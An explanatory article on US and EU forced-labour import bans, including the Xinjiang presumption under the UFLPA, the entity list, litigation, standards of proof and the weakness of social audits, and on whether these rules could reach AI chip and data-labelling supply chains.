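# Presuming forced labour at the border: can US import bans be adapted to AI data labelling and chip supply chains?

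## Forced labour, import bans and the two supply chains

A forced-labour import ban is a customs rule that bars goods made abroad by coerced workers. The United States has had one since 1930. For most goods, customs officers need some evidence about a product or its maker before they can hold it at the border. In 2021, Congress reversed the burden of proof for goods from Xinjiang, a region in north-western China. Officers treat these goods as products of forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise, a rule known as a rebuttable presumption. The case for it rests largely on the fact that outsiders cannot freely inspect workplaces in Xinjiang.

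Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) buy many things whose production they cannot inspect. A server contains silicon and metals from refineries several suppliers away from the buyer, and the data that trains a model may have been labelled by thousands of people whom the developer never meets. Can the law presume that this work was forced and require the buyer to prove otherwise? Chips pass through customs as goods, but labelled data usually crosses a border as a file or as part of a service, so there may be no shipment for customs to hold.

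### What counts as forced labour

The standard definition comes from the *International Labor Convention (No. 29)* (1930), a treaty of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards. It defines forced labour as work or service exacted from a person "under the menace of any penalty" and for which the person has not volunteered. Bad pay and long hours do not meet that test by themselves. The ILO's *Hard to see, harder to count* (2024), a handbook for survey researchers, sets two conditions that must hold at the same time: the person did not freely choose the work, and some form of coercion keeps them from refusing it or leaving. The coercion may begin at recruitment or only when the worker tries to quit, and the threat may concern a relative. The ILO warns that observation alone cannot establish these conditions. Researchers need information about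 consent and threats, which comes largely from workers.

The definition covers services as well as goods, and self-employed people as well as employees, so it can apply to a freelancer who labels images at home just as it can to a furnace worker. Section 307 of the Tariff Act of 1930, the US import ban, defines forced labour in nearly the same words but applies only to "goods, wares, articles, and merchandise". This mismatch causes much of the difficulty with applying the ban to labelled data.

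Private employers, recruiters and traffickers impose most forced labour. Forced labour is state-imposed when public authorities, or people acting for them, organise or compel the work, even if the workplace belongs to a private company. According to the ILO's *Global Facts and Figures on Forced Labour* (2022), 27.6 million people were in forced labour on any given day in 2021, and for 3.9 million of them, or 14 per cent, it was state-imposed. States may lawfully compel some work, such as military service limited to purely military work, or help in a flood. A second ILO treaty, from 1957, bans compulsory labour for certain purposes, including political education, economic development and racial or religious discrimination.

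The ILO's convention and Section 307 treat convict labour differently. The convention exempts prison work from its definition of forced labour if a court has convicted the prisoner, a public authority supervises the work, and nobody hires the prisoner out to a private company. Section 307 has no such exemption and lists convict labour separately from forced and indentured labour, so foreign goods made through lawful prison work can still be inadmissible in the United States. The ILO's exemption does not cover detainees whom no court has convicted, which matters in Xinjiang.

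### Labour transfers in Xinjiang

The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people whose homeland is Xinjiang. Adrian Zenz's *Forced Labor in Xinjiang and Central Asia* describes two systems of forced labour there. The first ran through the re-education camps, where Zenz estimates the authorities interned between one and two million people from 2017 onward. Officials began placing detainees in factory jobs in 2018. Zenz thinks these placements probably ended in late 2019, though most of the people placed likely stayed in the work. The second system, labour transfer, does not rely on camps. Officials class small farmers and other rural people as "surplus" labourers, train them, and move them into assigned jobs in Xinjiang or elsewhere in China. It began in the early 2000s as an ordinary migration and anti-poverty policy. Zenz says it became coercive as the government tried to move whole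 ethnic groups into off-farm work, and more so after the mass internments began.

Refusing a job is dangerous because the state that offers it also runs the detention system. Zenz reports that the authorities sent Uyghurs who refused transfers to the camps. Leaving is also hard, because an official "Unemployment Monitoring and Early Warning" system has flagged people who drop out of work since about 2021. End Uyghur Forced Labour (2026), a campaign coalition, describes further monitoring by employers, neighbourhood-level bodies and digital platforms. Officials may therefore never need to make a threat. The ILO's handbook says the same of state-imposed forced labour in general: the risk of not cooperating is often "more implicit than overt", and ranges from lost income to violence and detention. The ILO therefore advises researchers to assess this form of forced labour as a risk across a whole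 system, since they will rarely be able to prove individual cases.

A group of independent UN human rights experts took a similar view in January 2026. Their statement, published by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) as *UN experts alarmed by reports of forced labour* (2026), says that transferred workers reportedly have "no choice to refuse or change the work" because they fear punishment and arbitrary detention. The experts do not speak for the UN as a whole, as Justice Info's *UN experts alarmed by China forced labour allegations* (2026) notes. The US State Department's *2025 Trafficking in Persons Report* (2025) goes further and finds a "government policy or pattern of widespread forced labor" in China. In November 2026 the campaign group Anti-Slavery International published a legal analysis it had commissioned, *State-Imposed Forced Labour and Crimes Against Humanity in the Uyghur Region*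 (2026). The analysis concludes that the system amounts to enslavement, a crime against humanity, according to Webindia123's *Chinas state-imposed forced labour against Uyghurs constitutes enslavement, finds new report* (2026).

China denies all the allegations. In October 2026, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said "There is no forced labor in China" and accused the United States of using human rights as a cover for protectionism, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US blacklisting of Chinese firms* (2026). Chen Ruifeng, the minister for ethnic affairs, gave the fullest recent defence in June, saying that Chinese law prohibits forced labour, that everyone who leaves Xinjiang for work does so by choice, and that transfers exist to raise incomes. China Daily's *Forced labor allegations in Xinjiang denied* (2026) adds that rural incomes in Xinjiang grew by 8.1 per cent a year over the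 past five years.

The two sides give similar figures for the scale of labour movement but disagree about whether farmers could refuse to go. The UN experts cite a Xinjiang plan for 13.75 million transfers between 2021 and 2025, and China Daily reports 16.1 million trips by farm workers to jobs away from home over five years. One worker can move several times, so neither figure is a number of people, and some of the trips China Daily reports were surely ordinary job-seeking. Zenz himself grants that transfers can increase a farmer's income, but the legal test is consent, whatever the wage.

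The evidence of forced labour in Xinjiang is strong but indirect. Zenz, who works for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an advocacy body, relies on Chinese policy papers, internal state documents and interviews with people who have left the country. He estimates that up to 2.5 million people are at risk or affected, which is not a count of proven cases. The reports are also not fully independent of one another, because UN bodies adopted his distinction between two systems of forced labour. Interviews inside Xinjiang would be better evidence, but an auditor who asks a Uyghur worker about coercion puts that worker in danger, so a denial is weak evidence. UN experts are still asking China for unrestricted access.

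### From a ban on convict goods to a presumption

In 1890 Congress barred foreign goods made by convicts, mainly to protect free American workers from cheap competition rather than out of concern for foreign workers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 307 and U.S. Imports of Products of Forced Labor* (2021). Section 307 extended the ban in 1930 to forced and indentured labour, and to mined and farmed products as well as manufactures. Some senators feared that the wider ban would cut off imports Americans wanted. David Reed asked whether it would help Americans to deny them "such articles as coffee, tea, and rubber", all of which came from abroad and were often produced with forced labour.

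Congress responded with the "consumptive demand" exception, which let in goods made with forced labour whenever American producers could not meet domestic demand. The ban then had little effect. Between 1930 and the mid-1980s, officials considered using it in some 60 to 75 cases and kept goods out in eight. They issued a burst of orders in the early 1990s, mostly against Chinese goods, but none from 2000 to 2015. As more manufacturing moved overseas, more goods qualified for the exception. In 2005, cocoa made with forced child labour could still enter the country because the United States had almost no cocoa industry.

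Congress repealed the exception in a law that took effect in early 2016. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that enforces the ban, has since stopped more products than in the previous 85 years. By January 2026 it was enforcing 55 withhold release orders, which tell ports to detain particular goods, and eight formal findings of forced labour, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 307 and Imports Produced by Forced Labor* (2026).

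Tracing remained a problem after the repeal. The Congressional Research Service observed in 2021 that high-risk industries and regions are fairly easy to identify, but that it is much harder to tie forced labour to one factory or farm when suppliers subcontract, workers come and go, and audits are weak. Cotton is especially hard to trace because traders mix fibre from Xinjiang with fibre from other places, including the United States. CBP moved towards broader orders, and in January 2021 it stopped cotton and tomato products from the whole of Xinjiang. Congress already had a model for going further in a 2017 sanctions law, which presumes that anything North Korean nationals make, in any country, is a product of forced labour. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA), signed in December 2021 and enforced from June 2022, applied a similar presumption to goods from Xinjiang and from listed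 companies.

### How much proof, and from whom

All of these rules involve a burden of proof, which determines who has to produce the evidence, and a standard of proof, which determines how convincing that evidence has to be. Four of the standards used in US law matter here.

Reasonable suspicion is the lowest standard. An official needs specific facts that would make a sensible person suspect forced labour, but need not show that it probably happened. CBP can issue a withhold release order on this basis; the regulation requires information that "reasonably but not conclusively" points to forced labour. Probable cause is a higher standard, roughly a fair probability on the facts, and is also the test for a police search warrant. CBP applies it when it publishes a formal finding, after which it can seize goods as well as detain them. The Congressional Research Service describes such a finding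 in stronger terms, as a determination that the goods are "conclusively" subject to the ban.

The usual standard in American civil courts is the preponderance of the evidence, which means that a claim must be more likely than not. If the evidence balances exactly, the side with the burden of proof loses. Clear and convincing evidence is a much more demanding standard, under which the claim must be highly probable, though not beyond reasonable doubt as in a criminal trial. American courts require it before the state can permanently take a child from its parents. Both the North Korean rule and the UFLPA require it of an importer who accepts that the presumption applies but maintains that no forced labour went into the goods.

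Suppose an importer's documents leave an official about 70 per cent sure that the workers were free. Judges avoid putting numbers on standards of proof, but that importer would win an ordinary civil case and probably lose under the UFLPA. In Xinjiang, an importer may not be able to reach even 70 per cent, because interviews with workers there are weak evidence. The importer can instead argue that the presumption never applied because nothing in the shipment came from Xinjiang or from a listed company.

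### The two supply chains

An AI chip begins as quartz. Furnaces heat the quartz with carbon to make silicon metal, which is about 99 per cent pure. Chemical plants convert the metal into a volatile compound, distil the compound, and deposit polysilicon from it with only traces of impurity. Wafer makers melt the polysilicon, pull it into a single crystal and slice the crystal into thin discs. A chip factory then builds up circuits on each wafer over months. The Taiwanese company TSMC usually does this for the most advanced AI chips. Packaging plants, sometimes in another country, cut up the wafer and join the processors to memory chips. Assemblers mount the result on a circuit board with hundreds of other parts, add power supplies, cabling and metal cooling equipment, and ship a finished server. The company that imports the server may deal only with the assembler. Zenz names polysilicon and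 aluminium among the industries that take transferred workers, although the polysilicon he refers to goes into solar panels, and chip wafers need a purer grade.

A developer that needs labelled examples to train a model writes instructions and hires a specialist vendor. The vendor breaks the job into small tasks and gives them to its own staff, to freelancers who sign up on a website, or to a subcontractor, often an outsourcing firm in a lower-wage country, which does its own recruiting. A worker logs in and sees one item at a time, perhaps a street photograph in which to outline the pedestrians, or two chatbot answers to rank, and earns a wage or a fee per task. Journalists and researchers have documented low pay and distressing material in this trade, but neither amounts to forced labour without coercion. Reviewers and software compare the answers, and the vendor sends the developer a merged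 file. That file may identify each worker only by an account number, and the worker may not know which company ordered the job. Some workers rent or buy accounts that other people registered, so the account number may not identify the person who did the work.

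## What brings goods under the presumption: place, company or worker

Under US law, an importer has to rebut the presumption of forced labour only when one of three triggers applies to a shipment: the place the goods come from, the company that produced them, or the nationality of the people who did the work. None of these triggers requires an officer at the port to show that anyone coerced the workers behind that shipment. The older procedure, the withhold release order, starts from evidence of coercion.

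### Named goods, after an investigation

Anyone who suspects that a product was made with forced labour can report it to CBP, which can also open a case itself. Its investigators look for facts about a particular producer, such as whether the employer keeps workers' passports, withholds their wages or holds them to debts they owe a recruiter. If the facts support a reasonable suspicion, CBP issues an order that names the goods and usually the producer. Even its broad 2021 order against Xinjiang cotton and tomatoes did not cover other goods from the region.

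An agency that accuses a named producer may have to defend its evidence in court. In December 2024 CBP published a formal finding of forced labour against aluminium products from a company called Kingtom. CBP's Forced Labor Division had investigated and concluded that it had sufficient evidence, according to the U.S. Court of International Trade, the federal court that hears customs disputes. Kingtom sued. The court set the finding aside and sent the matter back to CBP because neither the published notice nor the heavily redacted record explained what the evidence was, according to Mondaq, a legal news service. The ruling did not clear Kingtom of using forced labour, but it showed that a case against a single producer can fail if the agency does not explain its evidence.

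### Place

The first trigger in the UFLPA covers anything "mined, produced, or manufactured wholly or in part in" Xinjiang. Officials do not need to know which factory made the goods, who worked there, or whether any of them came through a labour transfer. The presumption applies to goods from a highly automated plant whose few employees all applied for their jobs, just as it does to goods from a plant full of transferred workers.

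To presume forced labour based on place, the state must define an area and have some reason to think that part of the product came from it. The second requirement is hard to meet because Xinjiang aluminium looks like any other aluminium, and the customs papers for a server list the country of origin of the server, not of the metal inside it.

The words "wholly or in part", which also appear in Section 307, set no minimum share by weight or value. CBP works on the premise that a single Xinjiang input, however far up the supply chain, taints the finished product, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *DHS Adds 43 Entities to the UFLPA Entity List* (2026), a consultancy's briefing for importers. Suppose a smelter in Xinjiang makes aluminium, a mill in another province rolls it into foil, and a third company winds the foil into a capacitor, a small part that steadies the voltage on a circuit board.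 A factory in Mexico then solders the capacitor into a server that sells for hundreds of thousands of dollars. The capacitor may have cost a few cents, but the presumption covers the whole server, even though final assembly took place in Mexico.

There is a good reason for such a strict rule. If the law allowed, say, 5 per cent Xinjiang content, a trader could blend Xinjiang material with other material until each batch fell below the limit, and the forced labour would continue. But the rule covers far more goods than any customs service can identify in practice. Nobody traces every part of a server back to the mine, so what CBP stops depends heavily on which inputs it has learned to look for.

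The place trigger also misses workers whom officials have moved elsewhere. In *Camel Group Co., Ltd. v. United States of America*, Judge Lisa Wang (2026) notes that the authorities assigned minority workers to factories in eastern China under a programme called Xinjiang Aid. Goods from those factories may contain nothing from Xinjiang except the labour. The second trigger partly addresses this gap.

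### Company

The presumption also applies to goods "produced by an entity on a list", wherever the company's factories are. The list is the UFLPA Entity List, which combines four lists that the statute requires. A company belongs on it if it does any of the following:

- it operates in Xinjiang and makes goods there wholly or partly with forced labour (clause i);
- it works with the Xinjiang government to "recruit, transport, transfer, harbor or receive" forced labour, or members of persecuted groups "out of" Xinjiang (clause ii);
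- it exports to the United States products that companies in the first two groups made (clause iv);
- it sources material from Xinjiang, or from those who work with the authorities on labour schemes such as "poverty alleviation" (clause v).

The missing clause iii is a list of products and triggers nothing by itself.

Clause v is by far the broadest. Once a company is listed under it, the presumption covers everything the company produces, including goods whose inputs all come from outside Xinjiang. A company can be listed even if it has no coerced workers of its own and none of the Xinjiang material ends up in goods it sells to Americans.

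CBP applies the company half of the provision to components as well as finished goods, although that half lacks the phrase "wholly or in part" and could be read literally to cover only goods the listed company finished itself. Troutman's *DHS Adds 43 Companies to UFLPA Entity List in Largest-Ever Single Expansion* (2026), a law firm's note, also describes the presumption as covering goods that incorporate inputs from a listed company. This seems the better reading because Section 307 bars goods made "in part" by forced labour. If the law presumes that forced labour made a capacitor, then forced labour made part of the server that contains it.

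On 31 July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced the addition of 43 companies to the Entity List, effective 3 August, raising the total from 144 to 187. Freifeld (2026), in *US Bars Imports From 43 More Companies Over China's Alleged Forced Labor*, reported for Reuters that these were the first additions under the current Trump administration and the largest batch since the law passed. KPMG (2026) counts four of the companies under the labour-transfer clause and 41 under the sourcing clause. These add up to 45 rather than 43 because two companies appear under both clauses, according to the Department of Homeland Security's *Notice Regarding the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List* (2026).

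Alvarez & Marsal found that most of the companies added for sourcing have their headquarters outside Xinjiang. A buyer who checks only for Xinjiang addresses would miss them. The inputs that led to the listings include titanium sponge, petroleum coke, corn used to make antibiotics and the urine of pregnant mares, from which one drug maker extracts oestrogen.

At least two of the 43, Hunan Aihua Group and Henan Guorong Electronic Technology, belong to the electronics supply chain, though Alvarez & Marsal groups Henan Guorong with the aluminium companies. Hunan Aihua is one of China's largest makers of capacitors, and the US government believes that it buys chemical foil and other materials from Xinjiang. Freifeld reports that it sells to makers of consumer electronics, industrial equipment, cars and renewable energy systems, but this does not show that its capacitors are in AI servers. The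 list already included a chip maker, Ninestar, which also makes laser printers and has been on the list since June 2023, along with affiliates that include Zhuhai Apex Microelectronics and Geehy Semiconductor.

In late October the department added three related genomics companies, BGI Genomics, MGI Tech and their parent BGI Group, bringing the total to 190. The department said the companies help the Xinjiang government run mass surveillance using genetic data, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026), which reproduces much of the announcement. Surveillance is not among the four grounds. The department also said that the companies either source materials from Xinjiang or work with its government on labour transfers, according to *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations* (Tang,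 2026), but its statement does not specify which each company did. All three reject the allegations, and MGI Tech plans to seek removal, according to *3 Chinese genomics companies strongly oppose US blacklisting; 'forced labor' allegations absurd* (Ma, 2026) in the Chinese state-run Global Times.

### Getting on the list and getting off it

The Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force decides which companies go on the list. Its seven members are the Department of Homeland Security (the chair), the Departments of Justice, Labor, State, the Treasury and Commerce, and the US Trade Representative. Any member can propose a company, which is added if a majority votes for it. CBP, which enforces the list, takes part only as an observer.

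Ninestar brought the first court challenge. The task force had listed it on the ground that it had worked with the Xinjiang government on labour transfers, but gave no supporting facts. The company sued in August 2023 without first asking the task force to remove it, and argued that the government should have had to show that the allegation was more likely true than not. In February 2024, in *Ninestar Corporation v. United States of America*, Judge Gary Katzmann (2024) refused to suspend the listing but agreed that Ninestar could come straight to court. International Trade Today (2024) reports that he saw no purpose in making a company argue for removal when it could not yet dispute the evidence against it. Even after the government filed its evidence, Ninestar's lawyers could read the confidential parts but the company itself could not.

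Katzmann sided with the government on the standard of proof. The task force needs only "reasonable cause" to believe that a company meets one of the grounds, a standard he chose partly to match the one for withhold release orders. This was a preliminary ruling about which arguments were likely to succeed, though the court has since treated the standard as settled. Ninestar then asked the task force to remove it from the list, and the court paused the lawsuit in July 2024 to wait for an answer. In June 2025, the company told the court that the removal process was neither fair nor transparent, according to Trade Law Daily.

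The first ruling on a removal request came in another case, in August 2026. Camel Group, a Chinese maker of car batteries, had been on the list since 2023. The task force relied on a report by Sheffield Hallam University and a July 2017 post on the official WeChat page of Toksun County, in Xinjiang. The post named Camel as one of several companies that received workers from two mainly Uyghur areas further south during a "handover ceremony". Camel submitted affidavits, employee lists and corporate records, and argued that the programme had in any case ended in 2019. The task force rejected the request, citing further public material from 2023 and 2024 about transfers and recruitment events in the county.

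The county's post is fairly good evidence that Camel took part in a state transfer programme in 2017, since the county had no reason to invent it. But it is poor evidence about Camel's workforce six years later, and it does not mention whether any worker could have refused. The newer material helps to show what the workforce was like later, but not whether workers could refuse. The evidence may still be enough for a decision that needs only reasonable cause.

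Judge Wang held that a company already on the list must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it does not meet the grounds for listing. Neither side had asked for this. Camel wanted the government to prove its case on the preponderance of the evidence, while the government argued that reasonable cause was enough both to list a company and to keep it listed. Wang reasoned that an importer must meet the clear and convincing standard to rebut the presumption for a single shipment from a listed company, so it would make no sense to release all of the company's future shipments on weaker proof. She told the task force to reconsider within 45 days and left Camel on the list in the meantime.

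Camel also pointed out that CBP had already released some of its subsidiary's batteries. Wang answered that a shipment and a company raise different questions, since one batch can be free of forced labour while the company still works with the Xinjiang government. Her argument is orderly but has a gap, because the standard she applied to the company is one that Congress wrote for shipments. As a result, when the evidence for and against a company is exactly balanced, the government can list it and the company cannot get off the list, although the government would lose an ordinary civil case on the same evidence.

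Wang also decided what "out of" means in the labour-transfer clause. Camel argued that the clause covers only companies that move workers away from Xinjiang, and its own recruits had moved within the region. The judge read the clause as two rules. A company is covered if it works with the Xinjiang government to obtain forced labour, wherever the work takes place. It is also covered if it works with that government to obtain Uyghurs or members of other persecuted groups, but only if those workers leave the region. The task force does not have to find that the labour was forced under this second rule, which makes the company trigger depend partly on workers' identity.

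To use this trigger, then, the state needs some evidence about each company, but not much. The larger problem is coverage, because officials have to find each company, often from Chinese-language public sources that the authorities can take down, and then keep track of it. Officials had to correct the entry for Xinjiang GCL New Energy in the August update because it now trades as Xinjiang Goens Energy Technology. Corporate groups cause further disputes. Mondaq reports that Camel Energy, the group's American importer, is suing CBP over two shipments of batteries, arguing that it is not itself on the list. That argument should not help if its listed parent made the batteries, because the trigger depends on who produced the goods, not on who imports them.

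### Worker

The third trigger comes from the North Korean rule in the 2017 Countering America's Adversaries Through Sanctions Act (CAATSA). It covers "significant" goods produced wholly or in part by "the labor of North Korean nationals or citizens", whoever owns the factory. The Act does not define "significant", so CBP has some room to ignore trivial goods, which it does not have for Xinjiang goods under the UFLPA.

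Nationality can serve as a proxy for coercion here because the North Korean state selects the workers who go abroad, sends them in supervised groups and takes much of their pay, while their families remain at home within its reach. A rule based on the workers' nationality therefore covers the same arrangement in a Chinese garment factory or on a Russian building site, which a rule limited to work done in North Korea would miss.

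But the state has to know who made the goods, and neither the goods nor the customs forms show the workers' nationality. Employers also have a strong motive to hide North Korean workers, because the UN Security Council told its members to send nearly all of them home by the end of 2019. In practice, CBP has had to investigate particular companies and then act against them. In March 2022 it began detaining goods from Li-Ning, a Chinese sportswear company, after concluding that North Koreans worked in the company's supply chain. It took similar action against three more companies that December.

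Those cases look much like withhold release orders, except that the government had much less to prove. CBP had to establish who the workers were, but not how anyone treated them. That advantage disappears if the workers' identity is hard to establish, as it would be for people who label data from home through a rented account.

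## When it makes sense to shift the burden of proof

Place, company and nationality each stand in for coercion that nobody has shown in a particular shipment. Whoever makes an accusation normally has to prove it, so a rule that spares the government this work needs a justification. It has a good one when four conditions hold together:

- coercion is common among the goods or companies that the presumption covers;
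- inspectors cannot reliably tell coerced workplaces from free ones;
- importers can get the relevant evidence more cheaply than the state can;
- an importer whose goods are clean has a realistic way to prove it.

The conditions in this list are in tension, because if inspectors cannot tell a free workplace from a coerced one, an honest importer may not be able to either. Importers usually get goods released under the UFLPA by proving that they came from somewhere else, but that does not help a factory in Xinjiang whose workers are all there by choice.

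### Who can prove it most cheaply

Economists who study courts have asked which side can settle a disputed fact at lower cost. In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (1997), Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier model a dispute in which both sides know the facts but the court does not. Either side can pay to present evidence that settles the matter. The side with the burden of proof pays only if the evidence favours it, and otherwise gives up.

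Suppose that p is the probability that forced labour went into the goods. If the state has the burden, it pays for evidence in a fraction p of cases. If the importer has the burden, the importer pays in the remaining fraction, 1 − p. Putting the burden on the importer is therefore cheaper overall when

(1 − p) × importer's cost of proof < p × state's cost of proof.

If 60 per cent of the goods are made with forced labour and proof costs both sides the same, the importer should have the burden of proof, because fewer cases will then need evidence. If only 2 per cent are, the state should have it unless proof costs the state more than 49 times as much as it costs the importer. So the case for a presumption depends heavily on how common forced labour is, as well as on who holds the records.

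Importers often have better access to the evidence. Workers and unions may know about conditions on site, but companies hold much of the information about supply chains and recruitment (Anti-Slavery International, 2023). A buyer can also refuse to place an order until the supplier hands over its records, whereas CBP cannot compel a smelter in China to answer. This advantage shrinks with every supplier between the importer and the workplace, and a company that buys finished servers, for example, has no contract with the smelter.

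Hay and Spier's model does not cover cases where the importer does not know the truth or no available evidence would settle it. It also treats the amount of forced labour as fixed. Louis Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) starts from how legal rules affect behaviour. He argues that the strength of evidence a court demands should depend on how much harmful conduct the rule deters and how much harmless conduct it discourages. The best threshold therefore need not always be "more likely than not".

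An import ban deters harmless conduct when importers give up trade in goods made without forced labour because proof costs too much. Losing some of this trade may be worth it if the rule cuts off enough money from coerced work. But the rule also needs to treat free and coerced workplaces differently. If a factory loses its American customers whether or not its workers are free, the rule gives its owner no incentive to free them, only to move the work elsewhere.

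### Why audits fail under state coercion

Companies usually check labour conditions through social audits, in which inspectors visit a factory, read its payroll records and interview some of the workers. A careful auditor may find evidence of coercion by a private employer, such as locked dormitories or confiscated passports. But when the state is coercing the workers, the threat comes from outside the factory, so there may be no evidence on site and the paperwork may be in order.

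Zenz (2024), in *State-Imposed Forced Labor in the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region*, told a US congressional commission that audits cannot work in Xinjiang, or in factories elsewhere in China that receive transferred workers, because the workers cannot speak freely. He also accused Volkswagen of "audit-washing" over an audit, published in December 2023, of its joint-venture factory in Xinjiang. Whether or not that accusation is fair, workers could not speak freely even to an honest auditor.

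Auditors face pressure too. *Due Diligence in Contexts of State-Imposed Forced Labour* (2026), a submission to the European Commission by the Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region, warns that officials and managers may watch workers, stage interviews, control records and coach suppliers before a visit. It also describes two Chinese decrees from spring 2026. Decree 834 restricts collecting information about supply chains inside China without prior approval. Decree 835 forbids people and organisations in China from helping to carry out foreign measures that the government considers an improper extension of foreign law. The coalition reads Decree 835 as covering forced-labour import bans.

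An auditor who fails a factory may therefore be breaking Chinese law by helping to enforce a foreign ban, so passing it is less risky. The decrees also weaken the argument that importers can get evidence easily, since a supplier may not be able to answer their questions lawfully. Importers can still switch suppliers more easily than any government can.

The European Commission takes a similar view of audits in its June 2026 guidelines on the EU Forced Labour Regulation. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission warns there that on-site assessments and audits are likely to be "deeply compromised" where the state imposes the labour. The coalition's more exact rule is that authorities should not treat a social audit from an affected area as credible unless the auditors had unrestricted access and the workers could speak freely and unsupervised. An audit could meet those terms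 in principle, but it is hard to see how one would in Xinjiang.

The trade union federation industriAll Europe says the guidelines also warn against automatically relying on audits where management puts workers under pressure. Audits can therefore be unreliable even without state coercion, though an auditor who suspects a private employer can at least try to meet workers away from the factory.

### What a passed audit is worth

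A passed audit can be weak evidence that a factory does not use coercion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region has 1,000 factories, of which 600 use coercion and 400 do not. An audit passes 95 per cent of the clean factories, or 380, and 80 per cent of the coercive ones, or 480. Of the 860 factories that pass, 480 use coercion, which is about 56 per cent. A buyer who knew only the regional rate would have put the chance at 60 per cent, so the pass lowers that estimate by only about four percentage points.

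Now suppose the buyer asks for a record that 95 per cent of clean factories can produce but only 5 per cent of coercive ones can, such as several years of resignations and final wage payments, with matching bank records. In the same region, 380 clean factories and 30 coercive ones could produce it. The chance that a factory with such a record uses coercion is 30 in 410, or about 7 per cent.

| Share of factories using coercion | Chance of coercion after a passed audit | Chance of coercion with the harder record |
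|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 7% |
| 2% | 1.7% | 0.1% |

Clean factories do equally well on both tests, so the record is stronger evidence only because coercive factories struggle to produce it. If half of them managed to forge it, the chance of coercion would go back up to 44 per cent. Forgery is a particular concern where the state that organises the labour also issues the documents.

In a region where only 2 per cent of factories use coercion, the audit is just as poor at catching those that do. It passes 16 of the 20 coercive factories, along with 931 of the 980 clean ones. But a buyer has much less to worry about, because 98 per cent of the factories are clean. Even a failed audit is weak evidence of coercion there, since 4 coercive factories fail and so do 49 clean ones, which makes more than nine in ten failures false alarms. A failure would be a good reason to investigate further, but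 not to ban the goods.

On the same figures, if every factory had to produce the harder record, a presumption would keep out 570 coercive factories and 20 clean ones in the first region, and 19 coercive factories and 49 clean ones in the second. The evidence and the test are the same in both regions, but most of the factories that would lose their market in the second are clean.

Clean factories must also be able to get the record. Suppose that only 30 per cent of those in the first region could, perhaps because no independent body was free to check it. The presumption would shut out 280 of the 400 clean factories. It would also protect buyers less well, because 30 of the 150 factories that got through, or one in five, would be coercive.

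Nobody knows what share of Xinjiang's factories use forced labour, and counting them will not work if inspection cannot detect coercion in an individual factory. The coalition, drawing on Zenz's research and the ILO's handbook, suggests looking at the state instead. An investigator would ask whether there is a policy of directing people into work, whether the authorities have the means to carry it out, and whether they have done so in the region or industry concerned. Investigators can answer much of this from government documents, without putting workers at risk.

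This method can show that coercion is systematic, but not what percentage of workers are coerced. The case for presuming forced labour is strongest for industries known to receive workers from the transfer programmes. For the rest of Xinjiang's economy, the UFLPA assumes that coercion is common enough to justify the presumption, without requiring evidence for each industry.

### The European Union: the authority must prove its case

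The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3015* (2024) leaves the burden of proof with the government. From 14 December 2027, it will ban products made with forced labour, but not services, from the EU market. The ban covers all products from all countries, including those made in the EU. Forced labour probably taints a small share of such a wide class of goods, so a general presumption would mostly stop goods made without it.

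The European Commission will investigate suspected forced labour outside the EU, and national authorities will handle cases inside it. In the preliminary phase, the authority asks companies what they have done about the risk, and they have 30 working days to reply. The authority then has 30 working days to decide whether there is a "substantiated concern", meaning a reasonable indication, based on verifiable information, that forced labour is likely. If there is, it opens a full investigation, which it should try to finish within nine months. If it cannot establish a violation, it must close the case, but it can start again if new information appears.

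A case could take about a year even if everyone keeps to the timetable. Anti-Slavery International objected to the Commission's original proposal because suspect goods would stay on sale until the investigation ended. Under the final text, the ban still comes only with the decision at the end of the investigation.

To reach that decision, the authority needs "credible evidence" that forced labour went into the product, according to Linklaters' *EU Forced Labour Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary of the guidelines. This is less precise than the American standards. Both sides in a dispute can have credible evidence, and the phrase does not specify how far one side's must outweigh the other's. Direct evidence will also be scarce, because the Commission can inspect a factory outside the EU only if the companies concerned consent and the government there does not object.

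The guidelines make the Commission's task easier where the state imposes the labour. According to the coalition, the Commission must show that the authorities impose forced labour in a particular area and that the product is linked to that practice or area. It does not need to prove coercion at an individual factory. This is close to the place trigger in the UFLPA, except that the Commission must establish the link between the product and the area, while a US importer whose goods CBP has stopped must disprove it.

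The Regulation also requires a public database of risky areas and products, including sectors with reliable evidence of state-imposed forced labour. The database could help the Commission make its case, but a listing there does not reverse the burden of proof. It was due on 14 June 2026, but Van Bael & Bellis' *European Commission publishes Forced Labour Single Portal and guidelines* (2026) noted the following month that it was still missing.

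Companies cannot defeat an investigation just by refusing to answer. If a company or public authority withholds information, or misleads or otherwise obstructs investigators, the investigating authority can decide the case on the "facts available". According to the coalition, the guidelines also count non-cooperation as evidence even when another country's law prevents a company from cooperating, and say that it will generally be enough when combined with other evidence.

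Silence is evidence of coercion only if coercive factories are more likely to stay silent than others. If Chinese law stops every factory from answering, investigators learn nothing about a particular factory from its refusal. The coalition's argument that silence should always count as a sign of higher risk is therefore weak. A better argument for deciding against the company anyway is that any government could otherwise protect its exporters by making it illegal to answer questions. But that argument is about incentives and needs separate evidence that coercion is common in the area.

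Once a ban is in place, the burden of proof shifts to the company. A company can ask for a review at any time, but it must bring substantial new information showing that the product now complies. To have the ban lifted, it must show that it has eliminated forced labour from the product's supply chain.

One argument for the European approach is that it is fairer to companies, since none loses a market until an authority has set out its findings and evidence. It may also be better for workers when the forced labour is not state-imposed. Covington's *European Commission Publishes Forced Labour Regulation Guidelines* (2026), another law firm's note, explains that a company can avoid a full investigation by taking suitable steps to end the abuse, and that the authority can give it time to do so. This gives a buyer a reason to keep the supplier and press for back pay or the return of recruitment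 fees. The benefit is smaller under state coercion, where the guidelines accept that ending the relationship may be the only option.

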